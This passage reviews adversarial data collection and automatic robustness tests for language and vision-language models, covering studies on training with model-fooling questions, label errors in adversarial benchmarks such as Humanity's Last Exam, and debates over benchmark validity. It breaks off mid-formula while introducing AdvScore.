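An algorithm can avoid assuming the correct answer if it looks for disagreement instead. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, compared nine language models on pairs of eight-word sentences. Each model assigns every sentence a probability, so it implicitly predicts which sentence of a pair people are more likely to encounter. The method has three steps:

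1. A program searches for pairs in which one model finds the first sentence more probable and another model finds the second more probable.
2. People choose the sentence they would be more likely to come across.
3. The researchers count how often each model agrees with the people.

At least one of the two models must be wrong about each pair, so the search doesn't require the right answer. For example, GPT-2 preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA preferred the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

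When Golan and colleagues paired ordinary sentences at random, the nine models usually agreed with one another and their scores didn't differ significantly. The scores differed clearly on pairs selected to make models disagree. The program then replaced words in natural sentences to make two models disagree more strongly. On pairs of these artificial sentences, the three weakest models agreed with people less than half the time. Even GPT-2, the best model overall, often rated an artificial sentence at least as probable as a natural one that people preferred.

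Golan and colleagues argue that having people attack a model interactively is slow and expensive, and that the attackers are limited by their own ideas about how the model works. AVQA and AdVQA partly support this. Their workers kept returning to counting, which had fooled the models before, and may have overlooked weaknesses they didn't suspect. A search for inputs on which models disagree isn't limited by what people expect to find.

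The search is limited to cases in which the models differ. If every model gives the same wrong count for a row of chairs, the program would not select that question. This could matter a great deal for grounding, since several current models fail on many of the same descriptions in Ref-Adv (2026). The artificial sentences also tend to be strange, such as "This is the week you have been dying", so they are better for revealing differences between models than for representing what people say. Golan and colleagues tested judgments of probability rather than questions about images, though the same search could in principle run on two VQA models.

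### Automatic tests that take the picture into account

Newer automatic tests for grounding models try to avoid the windows-and-skylights problem. *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents PEELING, which shortens a referring expression and then checks it against the image. In the example picture for "A white bird stands behind two brown birds", either the bird's color or its position is enough to identify it, so the other can be dropped. But in "a man in a red shirt jumping on a skateboard", the red shirt has to stay, because the picture shows two men jumping on skateboards.

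PEELING uses ChatGPT to separate the object from its details, then builds shorter candidates. It uses a VQA model to check how many objects match each candidate, whether there is more than one, and whether any are reflections. It keeps the candidate only if all three answers indicate a single real object. Finally, it adds a back-translation, a synonym and a typing error.

On the new expressions, the accuracy of OFA-VG, a strong grounding model at the time, fell from 89.3% to 68.0% on RefCOCO, from 84.4% to 64.0% on RefCOCO+ and from 86.5% to 72.7% on RefCOCOg. Chang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found about 92% of the new expressions valid. If the model failed on all the invalid ones, they would account for up to about 8 points of each drop.

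Much of the remaining drop comes from the rewording. When the researchers only shortened the expressions, accuracy on RefCOCOg fell by just 4.6% of its original value, or about 4 points. Some failures do concern meaning. In one case, after the program shortened "blue bag with a D logo", the model overlooked the word "blue" and chose the wrong region. But failures caused by typing errors have little to do with understanding descriptions, though they are a weakness if users make such errors.

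The method also relies on a VQA model to count the matching objects, and the AVQA and AdVQA workers fooled such models most often with counting questions. The validity figure suggests that the three questions together catch most mistakes, but they are less likely to do so in crowded pictures, where descriptions are hardest to check and grounding models are most likely to fail.

In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each rewrite 1,000 questions from VQA v2 to add unnecessary details about visual properties or spatial relations. Crowdworkers answered the new versions to confirm that the original answers still held. Accuracy fell for almost every pairing of the model that rewrote the questions with the model that answered them, by up to 13% on questions with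 a yes/no or numerical answer. Gemini's additions caused the largest losses, including for Gemini itself, while GPT-4o's accuracy on its own rewrites did not change significantly. How robust a model appears therefore depends partly on which model rewrote the questions.

Other tests make many changes to each item and record whether the answer ever varies. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) calls a question stable if all its versions get the same answer. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was stable on more than 60% of items when a program reworded the question, on a similar share when it slightly altered the picture, and on only about half when it did both. These figures depend on how many versions are tested. Any single alteration to the picture changed about 7% of the answers, but 36% of the pictures had at least one alteration that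 changed the answer.

Simple rewordings cause less trouble. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports results for eight ways of asking about an object's colour. For the three main models, an average of 93.9% of answers matched the answer to the plainest wording, and all eight answers agreed 81.7% of the time. One larger model, InternVL-26B, was more sensitive, averaging 80% agreement. Rewording is now easy enough to automate that it can serve as a routine check. For *RECAP* (2026), GPT-4 produced five versions of every question in an existing benchmark, and only 8% had to be rejected.

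A model that ignores the words performs the same when they are changed, so stable performance can be misleading. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that rewording instructions to robot models lowered their success rate by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest loss among seven kinds of change. Further tests suggested that the models relied less on the instructions than expected and took cues about the task from the scene.

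A better test also includes edits that should change the result. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) combined paraphrases with rule-based changes to an object, colour or number in captions for 40,000 COCO images. A good matching model should give a paraphrase nearly the same score as the original and an altered caption a lower one. SigLIP and SigLIP2 sometimes scored the altered caption above the human one, a fault largely invisible in standard retrieval scores. The rules work because each one changes a known fact in the caption. The resulting edits resemble those in a contrast set, but cover only the few types of change that a rule can describe.

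Some programs now leave the question unchanged and mislead the model in other ways. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), every model tested lost accuracy on RefCOCOg when the prompt included a caption with false spatial information, although the expression and image stayed the same. Other programs write new questions. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to write questions that assume the picture contains objects it doesn't. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both a difficult question and its answer from an image. Writing new questions gives a program some of the freedom that AVQA's workers had, but a model's answers can be wrong on the questions that are difficult for models, so people still need to check them.

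### Failures that each method finds and misses

Automatic perturbations are good at finding unstable answers, which human attackers mostly miss. A worker stops and collects the bonus when the model answers wrongly, and usually tries a different question when it answers correctly, so the worker doesn't learn whether a small change in wording would have changed the answer. A program can generate dozens of versions of the same question, and because everything else stays the same, a changed answer can be traced to the wording.

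Rewording a question can't test an ability that the original doesn't require. Swapping in synonyms won't turn a question about a cat's mood into one about its tie. People find failures that rewording misses by looking over the picture for something the model might have overlooked. But their sentences are a poor guide to how common each failure is, because they try whatever they think will work. Searching for cases where models disagree can find failures that nobody suspected, as long as at least one of the models avoids them.

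A model's wrong answer to a human-written question can also stay the same when the question is rephrased. In the experiment described earlier, a program rephrased AdVQA questions for BLIP, and the model often repeated its mistake. A test that only checked whether the answer changed would have counted those questions as successes.

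## Controlled experiments on training with fooling examples

Fooling examples might also make good training data. Retraining in AVQA and fine-tuning on AdVQA by Sheng and colleagues each raised scores by a few points, but neither project compared this with training on an equal number of ordinary questions about the same pictures, which might have helped just as much. Most experiments that make this comparison use only text, so they provide only indirect evidence about grounding models.

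### Writers assigned at random

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports the most careful comparison. The task was reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by marking a few words in a passage. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a language model of similar size), and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Workers earned $0.75 per passage, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled a model.

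A question fooled the model if the model's answer had a word-overlap score, F1, below 40%. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the writer's answer and *R* is the share of the writer's words that the model included, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the writer marked "New York" and the model answered "New York City", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 80%, so the model passes. A stricter measure, exact match, counts only an identical answer as correct.

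The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. Suppose two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT. Those two went into the first set, two random questions from the same five went into the second, and two random questions from the group without a model went into the third. Each set had 11,330 questions. (The ELECTRA sets had 14,556.)

Earlier studies usually compared new fooling questions with an older dataset, so the two sets differed in their writers, pay, instructions and often their source material. Any of these differences could have explained why a model learned more from one set. Random assignment makes the groups of writers similar on average, and using the same passages and equal numbers removes two more differences. But only the writers facing a model could earn a bonus, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the model and the bonus. The adversarial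 sets also draw more heavily on writers who often fooled the model, whether through skill or carelessness.

The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, for RoBERTa after training on each of the BERT sets. The third column uses a test set from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), an earlier project whose workers wrote questions to fool RoBERTa itself. The last column is the average over 12 existing datasets, whose texts range from news articles to biomedical abstracts.

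| Training questions | Test: fooled BERT | Test: written without a model | Test: *Beat the AI* | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 21.9 | 38.0 |
| Random, from the same writers | 48.0 | 72.5 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
| Written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 12.8 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped with other adversarial questions, including those from a different project, but not with ordinary ones. On the 12 other datasets, training on questions written without a model gave the best average score, and training on questions that had fooled BERT gave the worst by a wide margin. BERT itself did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones.

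The clearest exception was DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic and comparisons. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on the random adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. This is consistent with the pattern because DROP's writers also had to fool a model.

The fooling questions still produced the lowest scores when mixed with older data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7%, and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0%, but adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%.

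Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding, since the random adversarial questions usually made better training data than the successful ones. Writers' wrong answers may partly explain this, since a mislabelled question can be mistaken for one that fooled the model. About 27% of the questions written against BERT were in the fooling set. If 5% of all the writers' answers were wrong and all of those counted as successes, they would make up nearly a fifth of that set. Errors on that scale could have survived, because other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers removed a writer's work only if at least a fifth of the checked examples were invalid.

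The fooling questions also covered a narrower range of topics. Questions beginning with "when" made up 13% of a sample written without a model, but only 4% of the questions that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" were rarer too. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers had little reason to ask for them. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT therefore sees fewer examples of these common tasks. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, which should keep the mix closer to the original.

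### Three opponents of increasing strength

*Beat the AI* adds evidence on how the choice of opponent model affects the training data. Bartolo and colleagues had workers write questions to fool BiDAF, a reading model that predates large pretrained language models, and then BERT and RoBERTa. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, a standard set of crowd-written questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

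The researchers trained new models on 10,000 questions from each collection, or on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores as percentages. Natural Questions contains real queries from a search engine.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
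| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on the questions written against BiDAF gave the best results of the three fooling sets on every test except the one written against RoBERTa, where it came within about a point of the best. It lowered the model's score on SQuAD by only 2.8 points and raised its score on Natural Questions by 4.1. Training on the questions written against RoBERTa lowered the SQuAD score by 10.7 points and the Natural Questions score by 1.2. Fooling examples can therefore remain useful after the model they were written to fool is obsolete, and writing them against a stronger model does not necessarily make them better.

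Bartolo and colleagues think that questions become less like ordinary ones as the model that writers are trying to fool improves. Doubtful questions may also contribute. For 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, none of three other people could give the writer's answer, compared with 17% for RoBERTa. The researchers removed such questions from the test sets but left them in the training sets, except that they discarded all the work of the least reliable writers.

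Some of the questions also fooled the model only because of quirks in a single training run. The RoBERTa model that workers attacked scored 5.9% on the test questions that fooled it, while copies trained on the same data from different random starting points averaged 26.7%. Training on the fooling questions raised the score to 41.0%, as the table shows, so a different starting point explains only part of the improvement.

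Unlike strong models, BiDAF could not learn from these questions. After training on 10,000 questions that had fooled it, BiDAF scored 11.6% on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7% after training on SQuAD. On SQuAD questions, it scored 20.9% after training on the fooling questions and 54.3% after training on SQuAD.

*Beat the AI* compares adversarial and ordinary writing less reliably than the randomised study does, because the SQuAD writers were a different group, recruited years earlier under different conditions. Its comparisons between the three opponent models are more reliable, since the researchers used nearly the same procedure for each.

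### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Both of these studies collected data against fixed models. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too short to show the benefits, so they ran 20. Their task was natural language inference with only two labels, which marked whether or not a statement definitely followed from the paragraph. To make so many rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

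They collected three datasets in parallel, with different workers for each:

- **No model:** workers wrote statements without seeing any predictions.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool the same RoBERTa model in every round.
- **Dynamic model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after each round.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and each round took about a day. At least three other people labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a statement if the first three agreed. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it if four of the five agreed. Statements that passed this check stayed in the data even if they had failed to fool the model. That left 7,684 statements from the group without a model, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group.

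Experts wrote the main test set without using a model. Three of the researchers wrote 680 statements about the same ten paragraphs, and five outside specialists wrote another 320, all aiming for variety and difficulty. After 21 unclear items were removed, individual crowdworkers chose the right label 93.2% of the time.

The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate after the first four rounds, when each group had contributed roughly 1,500 usable statements. The benefit of ordinary data then levelled off, while adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that model's accuracy was about 79%. The model trained on static data scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant. The dynamic dataset had the fewest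 examples, though each cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

Some of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa, the model under attack. When the researchers trained ALBERT, a different language model, on the three datasets, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. The dynamic data reduced ALBERT's errors by only about 16% compared with the ordinary data.

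The advantage did not extend to other texts. Wallace and colleagues tested the final RoBERTa models on MNLI, a conventional inference dataset, and on HANS, which detects models that rely on word overlap between the statement and the passage. The three models' scores were comparable to one another and to those of the model from before the experiment. Twenty rounds had improved RoBERTa's performance on these ten paragraphs but had not made it noticeably better at inference in general.

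### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of test set. In the 20-round study, the experts who wrote the test set were looking for difficult statements about familiar paragraphs, and adversarial data helps most with difficult items. On data from elsewhere, training on adversarial data made no clear difference in that study and usually hurt performance in the randomised one.

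Testing only on the original dataset can also miss such harm. When Bartolo and colleagues added 10,000 questions that had fooled RoBERTa to the full SQuAD training set, RoBERTa's score on SQuAD stayed at about 86%. In the randomised study, adding the questions that fooled BERT also barely changed RoBERTa's score on the original dataset (from 73.5% to 72.6%), but its average on the 12 other datasets fell by more than four points. The proportion of fooling questions may matter too, since they made up about a tenth of the training data in the first study and a third in the second.

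The number of rounds is not a fully convincing explanation, because the static group's data also overtook the ordinary data even though its opponent never changed. The change common to both groups over the 20 rounds was the amount of data about each paragraph, which reached about 700 statements, compared with three or four questions per passage in the randomised study. Workers writing freely about one paragraph probably run out of obvious things to say, while workers facing a model that already handles obvious statements have to look for others. With thousands of fresh passages, ordinary writers may not run out for a long time. Retraining the opponent seems to add a further benefit, which continued well past the third round, after which Shirali and colleagues could not prove that further gains were guaranteed.

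Wallace and colleagues attribute the result partly to diversity. The dynamic group's statements contained about 25,600 different pairs of neighbouring words, against 23,300 in an equally large sample from the group without a model. But the dynamic group's statements were 20% longer on average, which by itself would produce more pairs. The static group's statements were slightly less diverse than those from the group without a model when measured by each statement's similarity to its nearest neighbour, yet training on them still produced a better model.

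A reduction in shortcuts fits all three groups better. A model that saw only the statements, without the paragraphs, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time on the ordinary data, 69.3% on the static data and 69.7% on the dynamic data. Writers trying to fool a model have a reason to avoid wording that gives away the label, because the model will use it.

The studies also selected their examples differently. The 20-round study kept unsuccessful attempts and had several people check every label. In the randomised study, the harmful set contained only successful attempts, most of them unchecked. The random adversarial questions, which are closer to what Wallace and colleagues used, did much less harm. So there is a good case for keeping failed attempts in training data, even though a test set of fooling examples leaves them out.

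No study has yet combined random assignment, many rounds and a wide range of passages. Read cautiously, the evidence so far suggests that training a model on questions written to fool models can improve its performance on hard questions about familiar kinds of material, but prepares it poorly for unfamiliar kinds.

### Do the findings apply to images?

Some of the causes should carry over from text to pictures. AVQA's workers increasingly asked counting questions, much as the writers trying to fool BERT avoided dates and names, so a model trained only on the workers' questions would learn from a skewed sample of what people ask. Mixing in ordinary questions and failed attempts to fool the model is probably as sensible for pictures as for text.

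BiDAF's failure may also help explain why the models in AVQA learned so little. Like BiDAF, they were early designs that stayed weak on the kind of question that had fooled them. BERT and RoBERTa learned a good deal from the questions that BiDAF could not learn from, so a current vision-language model might learn more from AVQA than the original models did. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test because the data already exists.

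The benefit of many rounds is harder to reproduce with pictures. The 20-round study covered only ten paragraphs, and collecting 700 questions per picture for even a few thousand pictures would take millions of questions.

There is little controlled evidence involving grounding. The dragon-training competition outperformed paying workers a fixed price for their writing at equal cost, but it didn't reward workers for fooling a model, and its game world consisted of text.

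Later experiments with images found gains from training on hard questions. *NaturalBench* split its model-drafted questions in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. The share of groups with all four answers right rose by 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 10 for GPT-4o. Better vision may have contributed, but fine-tuning on perfectly balanced answers may also have weakened the models' tendency to repeat an answer regardless of the picture. Training on an equal number of ordinary, balanced questions and comparing the gains would help show whether the difficulty mattered.

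*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) collected questions meant to make a model describe things that aren't there. Workers wrote one question that the picture could not answer and another about a subtle detail, and language models helped produce more. Some questions had a false premise, such as asking about the colour of a hat when nobody is wearing one. Strong VQA models then answered the questions, and annotators discarded or rewrote the easy ones. Fine-tuning on the resulting data reduced the rate of invented answers while preserving performance on standard tasks, which suggests that hard examples need not damage ordinary abilities. But a model can improve on such questions simply by learning that a premise may be false, and easy examples might teach that equally well.

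In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled comparison in a physical setting. They trained a robot to pick up a piece of fruit and put it on a plate, using a spoken-style instruction and its camera views. For the ordinary data, a person steered the robot through 120 demonstrations. For the adversarial data, a second person interfered during 80 longer demonstrations by moving the objects or changing the instruction, such as by naming a different plate once the robot had grasped the fruit. The two sets were similar in size, at about 90,000 and 96,000 video frames.

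When the fruit lay near the centre of a normal-height table, the robot trained on ordinary data and the one trained on adversarial data both usually succeeded. When it lay elsewhere on the same table, the first failed every trial and the second succeeded every time. Across a mix of still and changing scenes, a robot trained on only a fifth of the adversarial data averaged 65% success, compared with 24% for one trained on the full ordinary set. These results come from only ten trials per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

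The ordinary demonstrations had kept the fruit near the centre, however, so the robot trained on them was tested on positions it had never seen. A fairer comparison would have used ordinary demonstrations with the fruit placed at random around the table. The second person was also making the task harder for the human operator, not looking for a trained model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that varied demonstrations help, but much less evidence for the model-guided attacks that produced AdVQA and AVQA.

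## Whether the tests are valid and fair

A test set built from a model's failures can have flaws that an ordinary test set cannot. The people who reported the failures may have been wrong about some of them. The questions may also reflect weaknesses specific to one model, leave out much of the task, or be hard for people too.

### False reports of failure

Suppose a model gets a share *e* of the questions wrong, and workers mistakenly reject a share *f* of its correct answers. If they also catch every real error, the share of reported failures that are false is

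*f*(1 − *e*) / [*e* + *f*(1 − *e*)].

The table shows the result when workers misjudge 5% of correct answers.

| Model's true error rate | Real failures per 1,000 attempts | False failures per 1,000 attempts | False share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 30 | 7% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

The workers are equally careful in every row. The false share grows because a better model gives more correct answers that workers can misjudge and makes fewer real errors for them to find. Without a check, sets of fooling questions would become less reliable as models improved, and a later model could lose points for correct answers.

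In AdVQA, the checkers rejected about 12% of the reported failures. If the model had been right in all of those cases, the writers would have misjudged about 7.5% of its correct answers. The real figure is lower, since some of the rejected questions were invalid. The same calculation for the first round of Adversarial NLI gives about 14%. So it is not pessimistic to assume that writers misjudge 5% of correct answers. If they misjudged 7.5%, nearly three fifths of the failures they reported for a model with a 5% error rate would be false.

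Checking helps a great deal if the checkers make independent mistakes. If each of AdVQA's checkers also misjudged 5% of answers, their majority vote would confirm only 0.7% of the false reports, and the false share in the third row would fall from 49% to under 1%. But people often make the same mistakes. If a writer overlooks someone half hidden behind a door and decides the model has miscounted, the checkers may well overlook the same person.

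The attacked model still earned some credit on AdVQA because some doubt about the answers remained after checking. Keeping only questions with unanimous answers would remove nearly all of that credit but discard most of the test, since all ten people agreed on only 27.8% of the validation questions.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The label problem is worse when few people can check the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 specialist questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees. About 14% need an image. A question went forward only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than random guessing. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

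Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them got past the models. If the contributor's answer was wrong in 5% of the cases where the models were right, then by the formula above, about 23% of the 13,000 questions would have had wrong answers before any human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees checked the questions in two rounds, which should have lowered that share.

Outside audits suggest that many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own software and independent experts to examine 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that models had to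 fail a question for it to be accepted. Hurried review probably contributed too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer.

Phan and colleagues, who had invited public corrections after the release, responded to the audit with their own check. On a health-focused subset, they estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong. Even 18% is high for a test on which the models of early 2025 scored under 15%.

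In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but they weren't all necessarily wrong. The errors the reviewers counted include faulty notation and flaws in the worked solutions, and they marked questions as uncertain when they lacked the right expert or an authoritative source.

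The effect on scores is more informative. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on items whose original question or answer was wrong. If scores on the other items stayed the same, between a sixth and a third of the items had such an error, which fits the other two estimates. However, Zhai and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, used models' repeated attempts as evidence about which answers were right. Human experts made the final decisions, but if their corrections were biased towards the models' answers, that would also raise the scores.

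Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and few people could judge the answer. Answers about photographs are easier to check, but that advantage will shrink if writers have to ask about smaller or more ambiguous details to fool stronger models.

### Questions fitted to one model

The model that AdVQA's workers tried to fool, MoViE+MCAN, scored 13.89% on the finished test, below the 16.79% of a program that answers "no" to every question. Sheng and colleagues then trained the same design again with a different random seed, which changes the network's starting point. The new copy scored 30.02%, about 16 points higher than the original. It scored nearly four points lower on VQA v2, so it wasn't a better model in general.

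The researchers offer two explanations. The workers may have overfitted to the copy they faced by finding questions that exploited its quirks. The comparison was also uneven, because for every other model the researchers chose the saved version that did best on AdVQA's validation questions, but they couldn't do this for the model that had helped produce those questions.

Choosing between saved versions seems unlikely to account for all 16 points, and *Beat the AI* found a similar gap between the attacked RoBERTa and its reseeded copies. Overfitting also doesn't require cunning from the workers, because two copies of a model will differ on borderline questions. If the workers attack the first copy, the test can include questions that only that copy fails, but not questions that only the second fails.

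Most of AdVQA's difficulty remained after the change of seed. The new copy still scored 59 points below people, and most other models scored within a few points of that copy. Sheng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the questions expose weaknesses of VQA methods in general.

The rankings are much less trustworthy. MoViE+MCAN ranks last if judged by its original copy, but eighth of twelve image-and-text models, ahead of both versions of UNITER and VILLA, if judged by the new one. Even the new copy may be at a disadvantage, as its 50.42% on yes/no questions is the lowest of any model with a published breakdown. With 36,807 test questions, random variation in which questions were chosen accounts for only about a quarter of a point. But a two-point lead could still mean only that the leading model's errors resemble MoViE+MCAN's less than the other model's do.

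Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a test made of questions that fooled one model rewards other models for differing from that model as well as for being better. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and those 20 become the test. Model B also gets 20 of the 100 wrong, including 10 of A's, so it scores 50% on the test. Model C gets 30 wrong but shares only 5 of A's errors, so it scores 75%. C ranks first even though it made the most errors on the full 100 questions. They point out that a developer could aim for this result by avoiding the data used to pretrain the model that the questions were chosen to fool.

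### Missing skills and unstable rankings

Bowman and Dahl also object that a set of failures doesn't cover the whole task. They call a benchmark valid if a much higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task, so a valid benchmark must test the full range of relevant skills. Keeping only the questions that the attacked model fails can remove those about skills it has already mastered. A later model could then lack one of those skills without losing points. For this reason, among others, they consider collecting failures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

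Bowman and Dahl have three other criteria: the labels should be reliable, the test should be able to detect small differences between models, and it should not favour models with harmful social biases. Questions that fool models have an advantage on the second. A few thousand questions can usually distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1%, the same proportional reduction in errors, takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 test items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even for a simple task. Making the questions harder is cheaper, and they accept that benchmarks need to be harder or larger. But they would rather get the difficulty from better design, for example by having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced sets, as Gardner and colleagues did with contrast sets.

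Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested several of these concerns on text. Hiring people to attack many models would have been expensive, so they mainly used AFLite, a program that removes easy examples from an existing dataset:

1. The program takes one model's internal representation of every example.
2. It trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training data.
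3. It discards the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly.
4. It repeats the process until few examples are left to remove.

Phang and colleagues applied the filter to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn. Before filtering, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the inference dataset MNLI. Filtering with the strongest model made the test harder for all of them. None then scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

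The models' ranking depended heavily on which one did the filtering. Some of this instability is unavoidable, because a few examples can reorder models that all score near chance. But there was also a consistent bias, as most models fell several places when the filter used the pretrained model they were built on, and none rose.

The filter also tended to keep examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, increasingly so as the filtering model got stronger. Some of those examples may have been mislabeled, and others may have had no single right answer. To illustrate the second kind, Bowman and Dahl ask whether a person who ate a burrito has eaten a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some people seriously argue that the answer is yes. A model trained on many such labels may learn to predict the majority's choice better than any one person can, and so appear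 superhuman. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these items and testing whether models can predict how people's answers are divided.

These results don't apply directly to questions that people write and check. AFLite selects from existing examples without new human judgment, whereas AdVQA's checkers could reject unclear questions. People also agreed more on the answers in AdVQA than on those in VQA v2.

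Phang and colleagues looked at two human-written sets, Adversarial NLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*. Both were harder for every model, and stronger models still tended to do better. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models scored around chance, but RoBERTa-large, whose design the writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below it. The 18 models included only two of the designs that writers had tried to fool, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests.

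*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that a large number of adversarial examples may give rare events too much weight. It also notes that most Dynabench tasks still had no human score, with AdVQA among the exceptions.

### The error rate as a measure

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections when they launched Dynabench. Their main reply is that attacks also provide a measurement, the validated error rate, which shows how often people can make a model fail and should fall as models improve. In 2021 the rate was about 33% for natural language inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. They caution that these tasks used different models and interfaces, so the rates aren't necessarily comparable.

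With this measure, model C would no longer come first in the example above. Each model would face its own attack, and every attempt would count, including those the model got right, so a model couldn't gain by making different mistakes from its rivals.

The rate depends on the writers as well as the model. Higher bonuses, more practice or a different limit on tries could change it. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers did. A fair comparison of models would therefore randomly assign writers from the same pool to different models, with identical pay and instructions.

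Such a study could be smaller than AdVQA. About 2,200 independent attempts would estimate a rate near 36% to within two percentage points. In practice the study would need more, because attempts by the same writer tend to be alike. The larger drawback is that writers would have to attack every new model, whereas researchers can reuse a dataset for free.

Bowman and Dahl would accept something similar. They suggest using a conventional benchmark for everyday evaluation and holding periodic competitions to compare how hard it is to write valid examples that fool different systems. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to attack models than about whether to turn the successful attacks into a standard test.

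Kiela and colleagues also propose ways to make the collected questions fairer. Writers could attack several model designs at once, each trained from several seeds, so that the quirks of one copy matter less. They could also start from natural sentences, and the researchers could add ordinary examples. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for models that don't exist yet, but they expect repeated rounds of collection to correct any model's biases eventually, as people exploit them. AVQA gives little support for this, as its retrained models remained about as easy to fool.

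### Hard for models or hard for everyone?

A low model score is weak evidence of a weakness specific to the model if people find the questions just as hard. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which is positive when people do better than models on the questions and negative when they do worse. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's skill and each question's properties from the same set of answers.

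In the version they use, every person or model has a skill β. Every question has a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ, which measures how strongly success depends on skill. The probability of a correct answer is

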